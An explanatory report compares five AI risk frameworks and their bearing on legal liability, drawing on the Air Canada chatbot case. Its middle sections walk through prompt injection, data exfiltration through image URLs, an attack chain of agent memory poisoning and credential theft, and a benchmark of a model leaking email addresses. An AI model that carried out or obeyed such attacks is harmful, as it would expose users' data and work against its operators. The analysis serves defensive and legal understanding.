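# Why AI risk frameworks disagree about harm and vulnerability, and what that means for liability

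## The five frameworks and the legal terms needed to compare them

An AI risk framework is a published document that sets out which AI risks an organisation should look for, or how it should manage them. Companies that build or use AI mostly consult five: the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, MITRE ATLAS, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. Groups ranging from volunteer security specialists to the EU's legislature wrote them, and the frameworks differ on what counts as a risk, a vulnerability or a harm. These differences matter when somebody loses money or gets hurt, because lawyers, regulators and insurers may draw on the frameworks when they argue over who should pay.

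In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02.

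Moffatt's case can be assessed as a possible security flaw, harm, breach of law or insured loss. The current OWASP list of security risks includes misinformation, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, though a security engineer might well say that this was no security flaw because nobody attacked anything. Moffatt lost money, which is a harm in the ordinary sense. The tribunal found that the airline had failed in a duty to its customer, but a regulator reading the same conversation would look for the breach of a different rule. Whether an insurer would have had to reimburse the airline depends on the wording of a policy that may not mention AI at all.

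### The five frameworks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for ranked lists of the worst security problems in software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is voluntary guidance on products built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Version 1.0 is dated 1 August 2023 (OWASP, 2023), and the current edition came out on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to SoS-VO's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) Applications*, the first list was mainly for developers and security experts who design and build LLM applications, though OWASP thought lawyers and compliance officers might also be interested. Hundreds of specialists contributed to the 2026 edition, and OWASP (2026) reports that the project tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents.

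MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the US government. Its ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is also guidance, in the form of a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. MITRE and a group of companies first released it in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the matrix as a tool for security analysts. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* dates the present name to spring 2021.

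The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) because Congress told it to in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary and is for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) dates the framework's release to 26 January 2023 and notes that no certification exists for it. NIST is now revising the text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

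The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), contains requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. Adoption is voluntary and open to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services. A company that adopts the standard can ask an outside auditor for a certificate, which Dhiman says typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), applies to the auditors. A certificate is evidence of how a company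 organises its AI work, not that a particular chatbot gives correct answers.

Unlike the voluntary frameworks, the EU AI Act is a regulation, binding throughout the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends it. The Act's duties apply to everyone in the supply chain, but mainly to the developer of an AI system, which the Act calls the "provider", and the deployer, the party that uses it. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a firm that has someone else build a chatbot and then puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

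The Act's duties also take effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the transparency rules from August 2026, including the rule that a chatbot must let people know they are not talking to a human. The obligations for systems the Act classes as high-risk follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

The comparison includes the Act, a statute, alongside four voluntary documents because companies and their advisers constantly measure the voluntary frameworks against it. They often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. Dhiman complains that such tables tend to imply that ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Act are largely substitutable. Their legal status differs, since ignoring the NIST framework does not in itself break EU law and a company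 can follow all of it and still break the Act.

### Harm, vulnerability and other security terms

*Harm* is a loss or injury to a person, an organisation, society or the environment. Moffatt's overpayment for an air ticket is a small example. NIST uses the idea broadly, and its list of those whom AI may affect includes individuals, groups, society, the environment and the planet. The AI Act does not define harm, although it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its closest equivalent is the definition of a "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Moffatt's overpayment falls far short of that definition. ISO/IEC 42001 defines *risk* more loosely, as the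 "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit. Suppose that one release of an airline's booking app displays any passenger's itinerary to anyone who changes a digit in the web address. That flaw may receive a number in CVE, the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities. A *weakness* is the general type of flaw from which vulnerabilities arise, in this case a missing check on whether the user has the right to see the record. Programmers make the same mistake in thousands of unrelated products, and the CWE list catalogues such weaknesses. Writers on AI often blur these terms. Paganini (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*, described the first OWASP list as one of "critical vulnerabilities", whereas OWASP describes the 2026 edition as a list of "security risks".

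A *threat* is a person or event that could cause harm, often by exploiting a vulnerability, such as the thief who collects passengers' travel plans from the booking app. A *control* is a measure that an organisation takes to reduce a risk, such as a rule that the chatbot must pass every refund question to a human employee. (ISO/IEC 42001 defines the term slightly more widely, to include measures that only keep a risk where it is.) According to the notes to that standard, controls may not always have the intended effect. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct policy, which could be seen as a kind of control, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

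*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow instructions its operator did not intend. The 2023 OWASP list distinguished direct injection, in which the attacker's input overrides the operator's instructions, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in an outside source the model will read. MITRE gives a real case of indirect injection from 2023, in which an attacker could put instructions on a website, wait for ChatGPT to read the page through a plugin, take control of the chat session and extract the conversation history. In 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

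A *hallucination* is a fluent but false or unsupported statement that a model produces without anyone having tampered with it, such as a refund period that exists in no company policy. The 90-day period that Air Canada's chatbot gave may have been a hallucination, but nobody outside the airline can be sure, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. An employee may have typed an out-of-date answer into a script. The cause made no difference to Moffatt's claim, but it matters a lot to a security team, because a hallucination, a stale script and a prompt injection call for quite different controls.

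### How the law decides who pays

This is because a claimant in *negligence* must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care (the conduct expected of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position), and that this failure caused a loss for which courts award compensation. Courts in common-law countries are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss but allow some, including negligent misrepresentation, which was in substance Moffatt's claim. Negligent misrepresentation also requires proof that the defendant made an untrue or misleading statement and that the claimant reasonably relied on it.

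The tribunal assessed these elements on the balance of probabilities, meaning "more likely than not". The duty of care came from the commercial relationship between airline and customer, and the standard was reasonable care to ensure that the company's statements were accurate and not misleading. The tribunal did not mention any risk framework in reaching its view of reasonable care. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, which the tribunal took as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were the difference, C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees made up the rest of the award.

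Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In practice the two routes are closer than this suggests, at least in the United States, where courts judging a product's design or warnings often ask whether a reasonable alternative existed. Product liability is mainly a remedy for physical injury and property damage, so it probably wouldn't have helped Moffatt, but it might help a customer who is burned after a heater's built-in chatbot tells them to bypass the safety switch. Whether software counts as a "product" depends on the jurisdiction.

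*Damages* go to the person who suffered the loss, and the size of the loss sets the amount. A *regulatory penalty* goes to the state, and a regulator can impose one even where nobody has suffered a loss. Under the amended AI Act text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000. The damage to the people affected is only one of many factors that determine the amount. A company could be fined under these rules because users were not told that its chatbot was a machine, but a wrong answer about a fare would not in itself breach that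 duty. A customer who lost money because of the wrong answer would have to bring their own claim to recover it.

A defendant can answer a claim by denying part of it or by raising an *affirmative defence*. This is a set of facts that, if the defendant proves them, defeats or reduces liability even when the claim is otherwise proven. For example, the defendant might show that the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the injury. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but its defence failed for lack of proof because it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Statutes can also create defences. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for one, as Dhiman notes.

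A *rebuttable presumption* is a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. A law might help claimants by presuming that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds its technical records, or help defendants by presuming that a company met its legal duties if it followed a particular standard. An adverse inference differs from a presumption because the court can choose whether to draw it. The tribunal drew an adverse inference against Air Canada. The only evidence of the bereavement fare was Moffatt's recollection of an employee saying by telephone that it was about C$380 each way. The airline was in the best position to produce the real figure but did not, so the tribunal accepted C$380.

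Under a liability insurance policy, the insurer promises to pay damages for which the company becomes legally liable, within the policy's terms, and usually to conduct or fund the company's defence. When somebody makes a claim against the company, the insurer checks whether the policy covers that type of loss and whether the claim falls within the policy period. Under some policies this depends on when the injury happened, and under others on when the claimant came forward. The insurer then looks for an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of loss from the policy. Generally, the company has to prove that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. The company bears the first part of any covered loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Fines are often not covered, either because the policy excludes them or because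 the law does not allow a company to insure against them.

If a chatbot misquotes a fare, insurance coverage would depend largely on which policy the company had bought. General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, and an overpriced ticket is neither. Errors-and-omissions insurance looks like a better fit because it covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in a company's services. Under a cyber policy, the parties might again argue over whether there was a security failure. An airline would not file a claim over C$650.88, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake to every customer who asks. If ten thousand customers had each lost that amount, the total would have been about C$6.5 million. The insurer and the airline would then have to settle whether that was one claim with one deductible or ten thousand claims that each fell below the deductible.

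## What each framework classifies

The five frameworks classify different things. OWASP ranks the risks of one type of software, and MITRE catalogues the behaviour of attackers. NIST provides a method for assessing any harm an AI system might do. ISO/IEC 42001 is about the organisation that runs the system, and the EU AI Act is mainly about what the system is for. As a result, some entries in one framework have no counterpart in another.

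These frameworks are also a small selection of those that exist. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk. A taxonomy is the set of categories into which a framework sorts risks, attacks, uses or controls. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, who work for the AI auditing firm Eticas, complain that almost all of these taxonomies list risks without showing how to test a real system for them.

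### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP classifies the risks of applications, meaning products such as customer-service chatbots that combine a language model with a database, a website and ordinary code. Its August 2026 list ranks ten of these risks. OWASP based the order mainly on a vote among practitioners and adjusted it using incident records. The rankings below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the new edition by the security vendor Invicti.

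| 2026 rank | Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Planted text redirects the model | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or add-on from a third party turns out to be compromised | 3 |
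| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or the training that shapes the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests trigger very expensive computation | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs rely on false statements from the model | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions and other text that the operator meant to keep from them | 7 |
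| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index through which the model looks up documents has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 |

OWASP kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition but changed the rank of eight, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. Each risk's code number follows its rank, so LLM07, which meant system prompt leakage in 2025, now means misinformation. A contract or audit report that cites "LLM07" without a year is therefore ambiguous.

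System prompt leakage is now a wider category called hidden context exposure. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, for example "be polite and never discuss competitors". The hidden context also includes descriptions of the model's tools and policy documents that the application supplies in the background. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it, and so to keep passwords out of it. The severity of a leak depends on its contents, since an extracted password could let an attacker into the company's systems but an extracted instruction about politeness is barely worth recording.

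The ninth risk concerns applications that look up documents before they answer. The software converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Where several companies share one index, an attacker at one of them may be able to infer the contents of another's documents, even if the login system works correctly. The tenth risk arises after the model has answered. Some chat programs automatically fetch any image whose web address appears in the model's output, so an attacker who gets the model to write stolen data into such an address will receive the data when the program requests the image.

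The ten entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, excessive agency is a design choice, and "supply chain" refers to where a problem came from. One incident can easily fall under three of them. Suppose hidden text in an email instructs an AI office assistant to forward the customer file to a stranger, which it can do only because someone gave it access it didn't need. A lawyer could attribute the loss to the injection or to the excessive permissions, and the list does not show which matters more.

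Misinformation needs no attacker to cause harm. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's commentary, describes it this way: "The model was simply wrong, and something downstream believed it." Excessive agency can also cause damage without an attacker, if a model with too much access makes a mistake. The rest of the list is mostly about people who mean harm.

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. OWASP (2025) released it on 10 December 2025 with input from more than 100 security researchers and other specialists. Its risks are numbered ASI01 to ASI10 and include goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to achieve. The 2026 LLM list is the first edition to separate the two lists explicitly. It covers models used as components of an application and leaves to the agentic list those that act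 with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems.

A chatbot that only answers questions about fares falls under the LLM list. If the airline lets it issue refunds and remember customers between visits, the agentic list applies as well. The lists overlap, since excessive agency remains on the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the agentic one, even though it is entirely about tools and permissions. According to Invicti, OWASP says that neither list is complete on its own. In September 2026 OWASP added an Agent Control Standard, a document on securing agents.

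The OWASP Top 10 explains each risk, describes attack scenarios and suggests mitigations. It does not score individual products or rate them as pass or fail.

### Attackers' behaviour in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Each column is a *tactic*, an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or stealing data. The column lists *techniques* for achieving that aim, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

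Suppose an airline's AI assistant reads incoming email, and an attacker sends a message that plants a false instruction that stays in the assistant's memory. ATLAS lists this as AI Agent Context Poisoning, under the tactic of persistence. The attacker then finds a password in the documents that the assistant can search (RAG Credential Harvesting, under credential access). Finally, the attacker gets the assistant to send out customer records through its own email tool (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, under exfiltration). MITRE added all three techniques in September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025). An analyst using the OWASP list might record the whole episode as prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. The ATLAS entries preserve the order of events, which is more useful for deciding at which step to stop the next attack.

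The same release introduced three levels of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a security exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter the matrix by these levels (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). The levels do not rank techniques by danger, since a "realized" technique may have been used once with trivial results, while one that is only "feasible" could be devastating. Still, a claimant arguing that a company should have foreseen an attack would much prefer the technique to be marked "realized".

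MITRE's change log for ATLAS version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites the change log. EC-Council, a training and certification body, gives undated figures of 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 presumably includes sub-techniques, since version 5.1.0 already had 140 techniques and sub-techniques combined.

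These totals go out of date quickly because MITRE now publishes monthly. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes a release last modified on 27 May 2026. Part of the growth comes from a project in which Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens and other companies helped MITRE write more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents. The growth therefore doesn't show that AI systems became twice as dangerous within a year.

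CyberDefenders calls ATLAS "adversary-centric" because it describes what attackers do, not which controls to buy. That is broadly right, although ATLAS also includes mitigations, each linked to the techniques it is meant to counter.

Most of ATLAS is about damage to the AI system and its owner. The main exception is the External Harms technique, under the tactic of impact, which covers attackers who use their access to a system to cause harm outside it. Its sub-techniques are financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and the theft of AI intellectual property. If a criminal takes control of a bank's chatbot and talks customers into transferring money, the customers' losses fall under External Harms. Jake Moffatt also lost money because of what a chatbot said, but ATLAS does not cover his loss, because every technique in it is something an adversary does and no adversary was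 involved with Air Canada's chatbot.

### NIST's functions, traits and harms

NIST's framework covers any negative effect of an AI system, whether the cause is an attack, a design error, poor data or a user who trusts the system too much. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes AI risk as "socio-technical", meaning that it comes from both the technology and who uses it, how and in what setting.

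The work falls under four functions. *Govern* covers the whole organisation, including who is responsible for AI and what its policies are. The other three can be applied to a particular system. For an airline chatbot, *map* would mean establishing what it is for, who will use it and what could happen to them if it is wrong. Under *measure*, the airline might compare several hundred of the chatbot's answers with the real fare rules. *Manage* means deciding which problems to deal with first, then dealing with them.

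NIST also lists seven traits of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and control of harmful bias. Security, the main subject of OWASP and the only subject of ATLAS, is part of one trait. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy fails on validity and reliability even if nobody has attacked it.

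The framework sorts harms into three categories by who or what suffers them. Harm to people includes damage to an individual's rights, safety or economic opportunities, discrimination against a group, and damage to society, for example to democratic participation. Harm to an organisation includes monetary loss, security breaches and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the financial system, supply chains and the natural environment.

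In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, with more than 200 suggested actions, Dhiman notes. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
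- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too heavily on a system
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with third-party models, data and software

NIST's profile treats prompt injection, first on OWASP's list, as one part of information security. Several of NIST's other entries, such as environmental impacts and intellectual property, have no entry of their own in the OWASP Top 10. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, a reprint of the profile, says future revisions will add to the twelve risks as evidence accumulates.

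NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves "risk tolerance", the readiness to bear risk in pursuit of an objective, to each organisation and the laws and sector rules that apply to it. The nearest thing to a fixed limit is the advice to safely stop developing or using a system when, for instance, severe harms are already occurring, until the organisation can manage the risk. Two airlines with identical chatbots could follow NIST's framework carefully and still reach different decisions about whether to launch.

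They might not even get the same measurements. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The test placed people's email addresses in the model's input and then tried to get the model to disclose them. The model did so in 0 per cent of trials when the prompt contained no example of a model giving away an address, 51 per cent with one example and 84 per cent with three. Those results score 1, 4 and 5 on the Eticas severity scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The model is long out of date and the scale is the firm's own, but the difficulty is general because the same product looks safe or very unsafe depending on how determined an attacker the tester imitates. NIST acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on robust ways to measure AI risk.

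NIST has a separate taxonomy for attacks. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026, Special Publication 2400-102), sorts them by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. It continues an older NIST series, whose 2025 edition divided attackers' objectives into making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information and, for generative AI, getting round restrictions on its use.

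A company that says it "follows NIST on AI risk" could therefore mean either the risk management framework or the draft attack taxonomy. The framework would cover Moffatt's case, but the taxonomy would not. The taxonomy is much closer to ATLAS than to the framework. But ATLAS is organised around the steps of an attack and its supporting cases, while the taxonomy sets out concepts and definitions intended to give later standards a common language.

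### The management system in ISO/IEC 42001

A company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without using any particular list of AI failures, because the standard applies to how the company makes decisions. It requires the company to define the scope of its management system and its role, such as developer or user of AI, and then to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The company must identify risks that could help or hinder its objectives for AI, assess their possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and, where applicable, assess how likely they are. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

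The organisation then chooses controls. Annex A contains 38, grouped under nine objectives. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* covers subjects including AI policies, the division of responsibilities, system development, data governance and suppliers. None of these subjects is an attack or an injury. The organisation compares its chosen controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones, but it does not have to adopt all 38. Mohandas describes them as controls that organisations "may implement". The organisation must, however, produce a "statement of applicability" that lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

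Annex C lists risk sources, including lack of transparency, the level of automation and problems specific to machine learning. The annex is informative, which in standards means that it contains no requirements, so an auditor could not refuse a certificate merely because a company had drawn up its own list.

A separate impact assessment covers the possible consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and societies, including the consequences of foreseeable misuse. It is the assessment most likely to identify losses to people outside the organisation. For example, an airline might have the objective of answering four out of five enquiries without a human. A chatbot that invents a refund policy could still meet that target, so a risk assessment confined to the airline's objectives could miss the problem. The impact assessment should identify the loss to a customer who buys a ticket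 because of the chatbot's answer.

The organisation sets the boundaries of its management system, so a certificate may cover one division and leave out the team that built the chatbot in dispute. The organisation also sets its own risk criteria, within the law, so a cautious bank and a start-up that accepts more risk can both be certified. The ISO/IEC text has been a European standard since March 2026, when the standards body CEN approved it without changes.

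### Uses of AI under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system chiefly by its *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same language model may be almost unregulated in a tool for drafting marketing emails and heavily regulated in a product for ranking job applicants.

Article 5 bans practices such as some forms of social scoring and harmful manipulation. According to Dhiman, a 2026 amendment extended the ban to child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented, effective 2 December 2026.

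High-risk systems rank below the banned ones, and Article 6 defines them in two ways. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Software that helps to diagnose disease from medical scans is a typical example. A system is also generally high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. These duties now start later than originally planned.

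Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work, health, behaviour or finances.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems. The Act's risk tiers can overlap, although commentators often draw them as a four-level pyramid (prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk). For example, a chatbot that interviews job candidates is probably high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. The Act imposes few duties for most other AI systems.

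Scholars whom Dhiman cites object that this approach is static, because a system's category depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list and not on how much harm it does in practice. The approach does help companies, because a provider can usually work out its duties before it has any data about accidents. A deployer can also change a system's category by using it for a new purpose. A business that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants, for example, may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow.

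Classifying by intended purpose does not work well for general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses. The Act therefore has a separate category for models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and whose effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the provider can contest the classification. The amount of computation is a rough proxy for danger, and can't be used to predict what any one customer will do with the model.

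Only a small part of this scheme concerns attackers. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities, and it lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not use the term prompt injection, though an injection could well count as an input designed to make the model err. Galdon Clavell and colleagues rate the paragraph as only a "narrow" fit for leaks of personal data, because it refers to confidentiality *attacks*. That wording does not cover a system that reveals a customer's address by accident, though EU data protection law almost certainly does.

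The Act also classifies events after they have happened. Providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident" to the authorities, a category that includes deaths and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. An event can qualify even if the AI system led to it only indirectly, and the definition requires neither an attack nor a financial loss. If a recruitment tool systematically rejected qualified women, that could be a serious incident even if they all soon found better jobs. A prompt injection that exposed a company's pricing strategy might seriously harm the company without meeting the definition.

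### How the definitions of risk differ

The three broader frameworks define risk differently. Under the AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, so it is always bad. NIST defines it as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be good or bad. In a concept paper before the framework, NIST said it wanted a broader interpretation than those that considered only negative consequences. The ISO definitions are broader still. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to the effect of uncertainty, but still requires risk assessments to identify risks that "aid or prevent" the organisation's AI objectives.

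The definitions of risk are closer than they look. NIST adapted its wording on positive and negative impacts from ISO 31000, and for negative impacts it also combines the likelihood of harm with its magnitude. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to use its own sector's definition, and gives the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51 as an example. Guide 51, which covers how to write safety standards, defines risk in practically the same way as the AI Act. A company can therefore run an ISO/IEC 42001 system on the EU's definition, although the standard does not require it to.

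The larger difference is in who applies the definition, and when. A hypothetical lender uses AI to score applications for small consumer loans. Of 10,000 applicants a year, the system wrongly marks 200 for refusal. Staff review every refusal and correct 180 of these errors. The other 20 applicants borrow elsewhere and pay €150 more each, or €3,000 in total. Better decisions reduce the lender's bad debts by €400,000.

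Under the AI Act, this system is high-risk. Annex III lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness, and the lender cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption because scoring individuals is profiling. The €3,000 figure does not affect this classification. The EU legislature weighed probability and severity for credit scoring in general when it wrote the list, and the lender's measurements of its own system matter only later, in the risk management the Act requires.

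A team using the NIST framework might well give the same system a low priority, because one applicant in 500 suffers a modest loss and human review catches most of the errors. The result would change if all 20 belonged to the same ethnic minority, since NIST counts discrimination as a harm separate from financial loss. But the team would have to look for that pattern and decide how much weight to give it.

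Under ISO/IEC 42001, the assessment also includes the €400,000 as a positive effect on the lender's objectives. The lender's management could accept the remaining risk under its own criteria and record the decision, as long as it had also assessed the consequences for the applicants, and an auditor might find nothing wrong with that. The OWASP list would not apply to a conventional scoring model that contains no language model. ATLAS would be relevant only to deliberate attacks, such as applicants falsifying their data to get a better score.

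Dhiman also uses credit scoring as an example and recommends that companies record the results under the Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 separately rather than averaging them. The ranking of two systems can reverse between the Act and the NIST framework. An airline chatbot that answers questions about refunds normally has only transparency duties under the Act, but if it gives ten thousand customers the same wrong answer, a NIST assessment could easily put it above the lender's scoring system.

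The table compares the five frameworks on the points that matter most when somebody later has to fit a particular loss into them.

| Framework | What it classifies | Whose loss counts | Attacker required? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risks of applications built on language models | Mainly the organisation running the application, and its users | For most entries, but not for misinformation or excessive agency | A ranked list with attack scenarios and mitigations |
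| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | The victim of the attack, and outsiders under External Harms | Yes | A catalogue with evidence levels, mitigations and case studies |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks of an AI system in its context of use | People, organisations and ecosystems | No | The organisation's own priorities and records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | The organisation, individuals and societies | No | A statement of applicability and, if the organisation wants one, a certificate |
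| EU AI Act | Uses of AI by intended purpose, and general-purpose models by capability | Mainly people whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at stake | No, except for the attacks in Article 15(5) | A legal category with binding duties and possible fines |

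## Why the frameworks came out differently

The five frameworks differ partly because their writers had different readers in mind, used different methods, came under different political pressures and revised their texts at different times.

### Purpose and audience

Suppose a travel agency's AI assistant has permission to delete bookings and deletes 50 of them by mistake. An application developer wants to know which permission to remove. A threat analyst has nothing to investigate, since nobody attacked the agency. The agency's manager has to work out how badly the mistake affects the customers and whether to keep the assistant running. A certification auditor checks whether the agency had assessed the risk and made somebody responsible for it. A market regulator needs to know who supplied the assistant, for what purpose, and whether it met the legal requirements for that purpose.

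The frameworks serve people who need different units of analysis. The developer works with design flaws, the analyst with steps in an attack, the manager with consequences, the auditor with requirements, and the regulator with products and their uses. A catalogue of attack techniques would be of little use to the auditor, and the developer couldn't use an auditor's certificate to find out which permission caused a problem.

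People sort even the same ten OWASP risks differently, depending on their purpose. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology site, groups them by where a defence would go. Defences against six of the risks belong on the path of a single request, where a developer can limit the model's access and check its output. Supply chain problems and poisoning can arise long before any request, so they need checks on where models and data came from. Unbounded consumption calls for spending limits, and misinformation calls for ways to verify answers.

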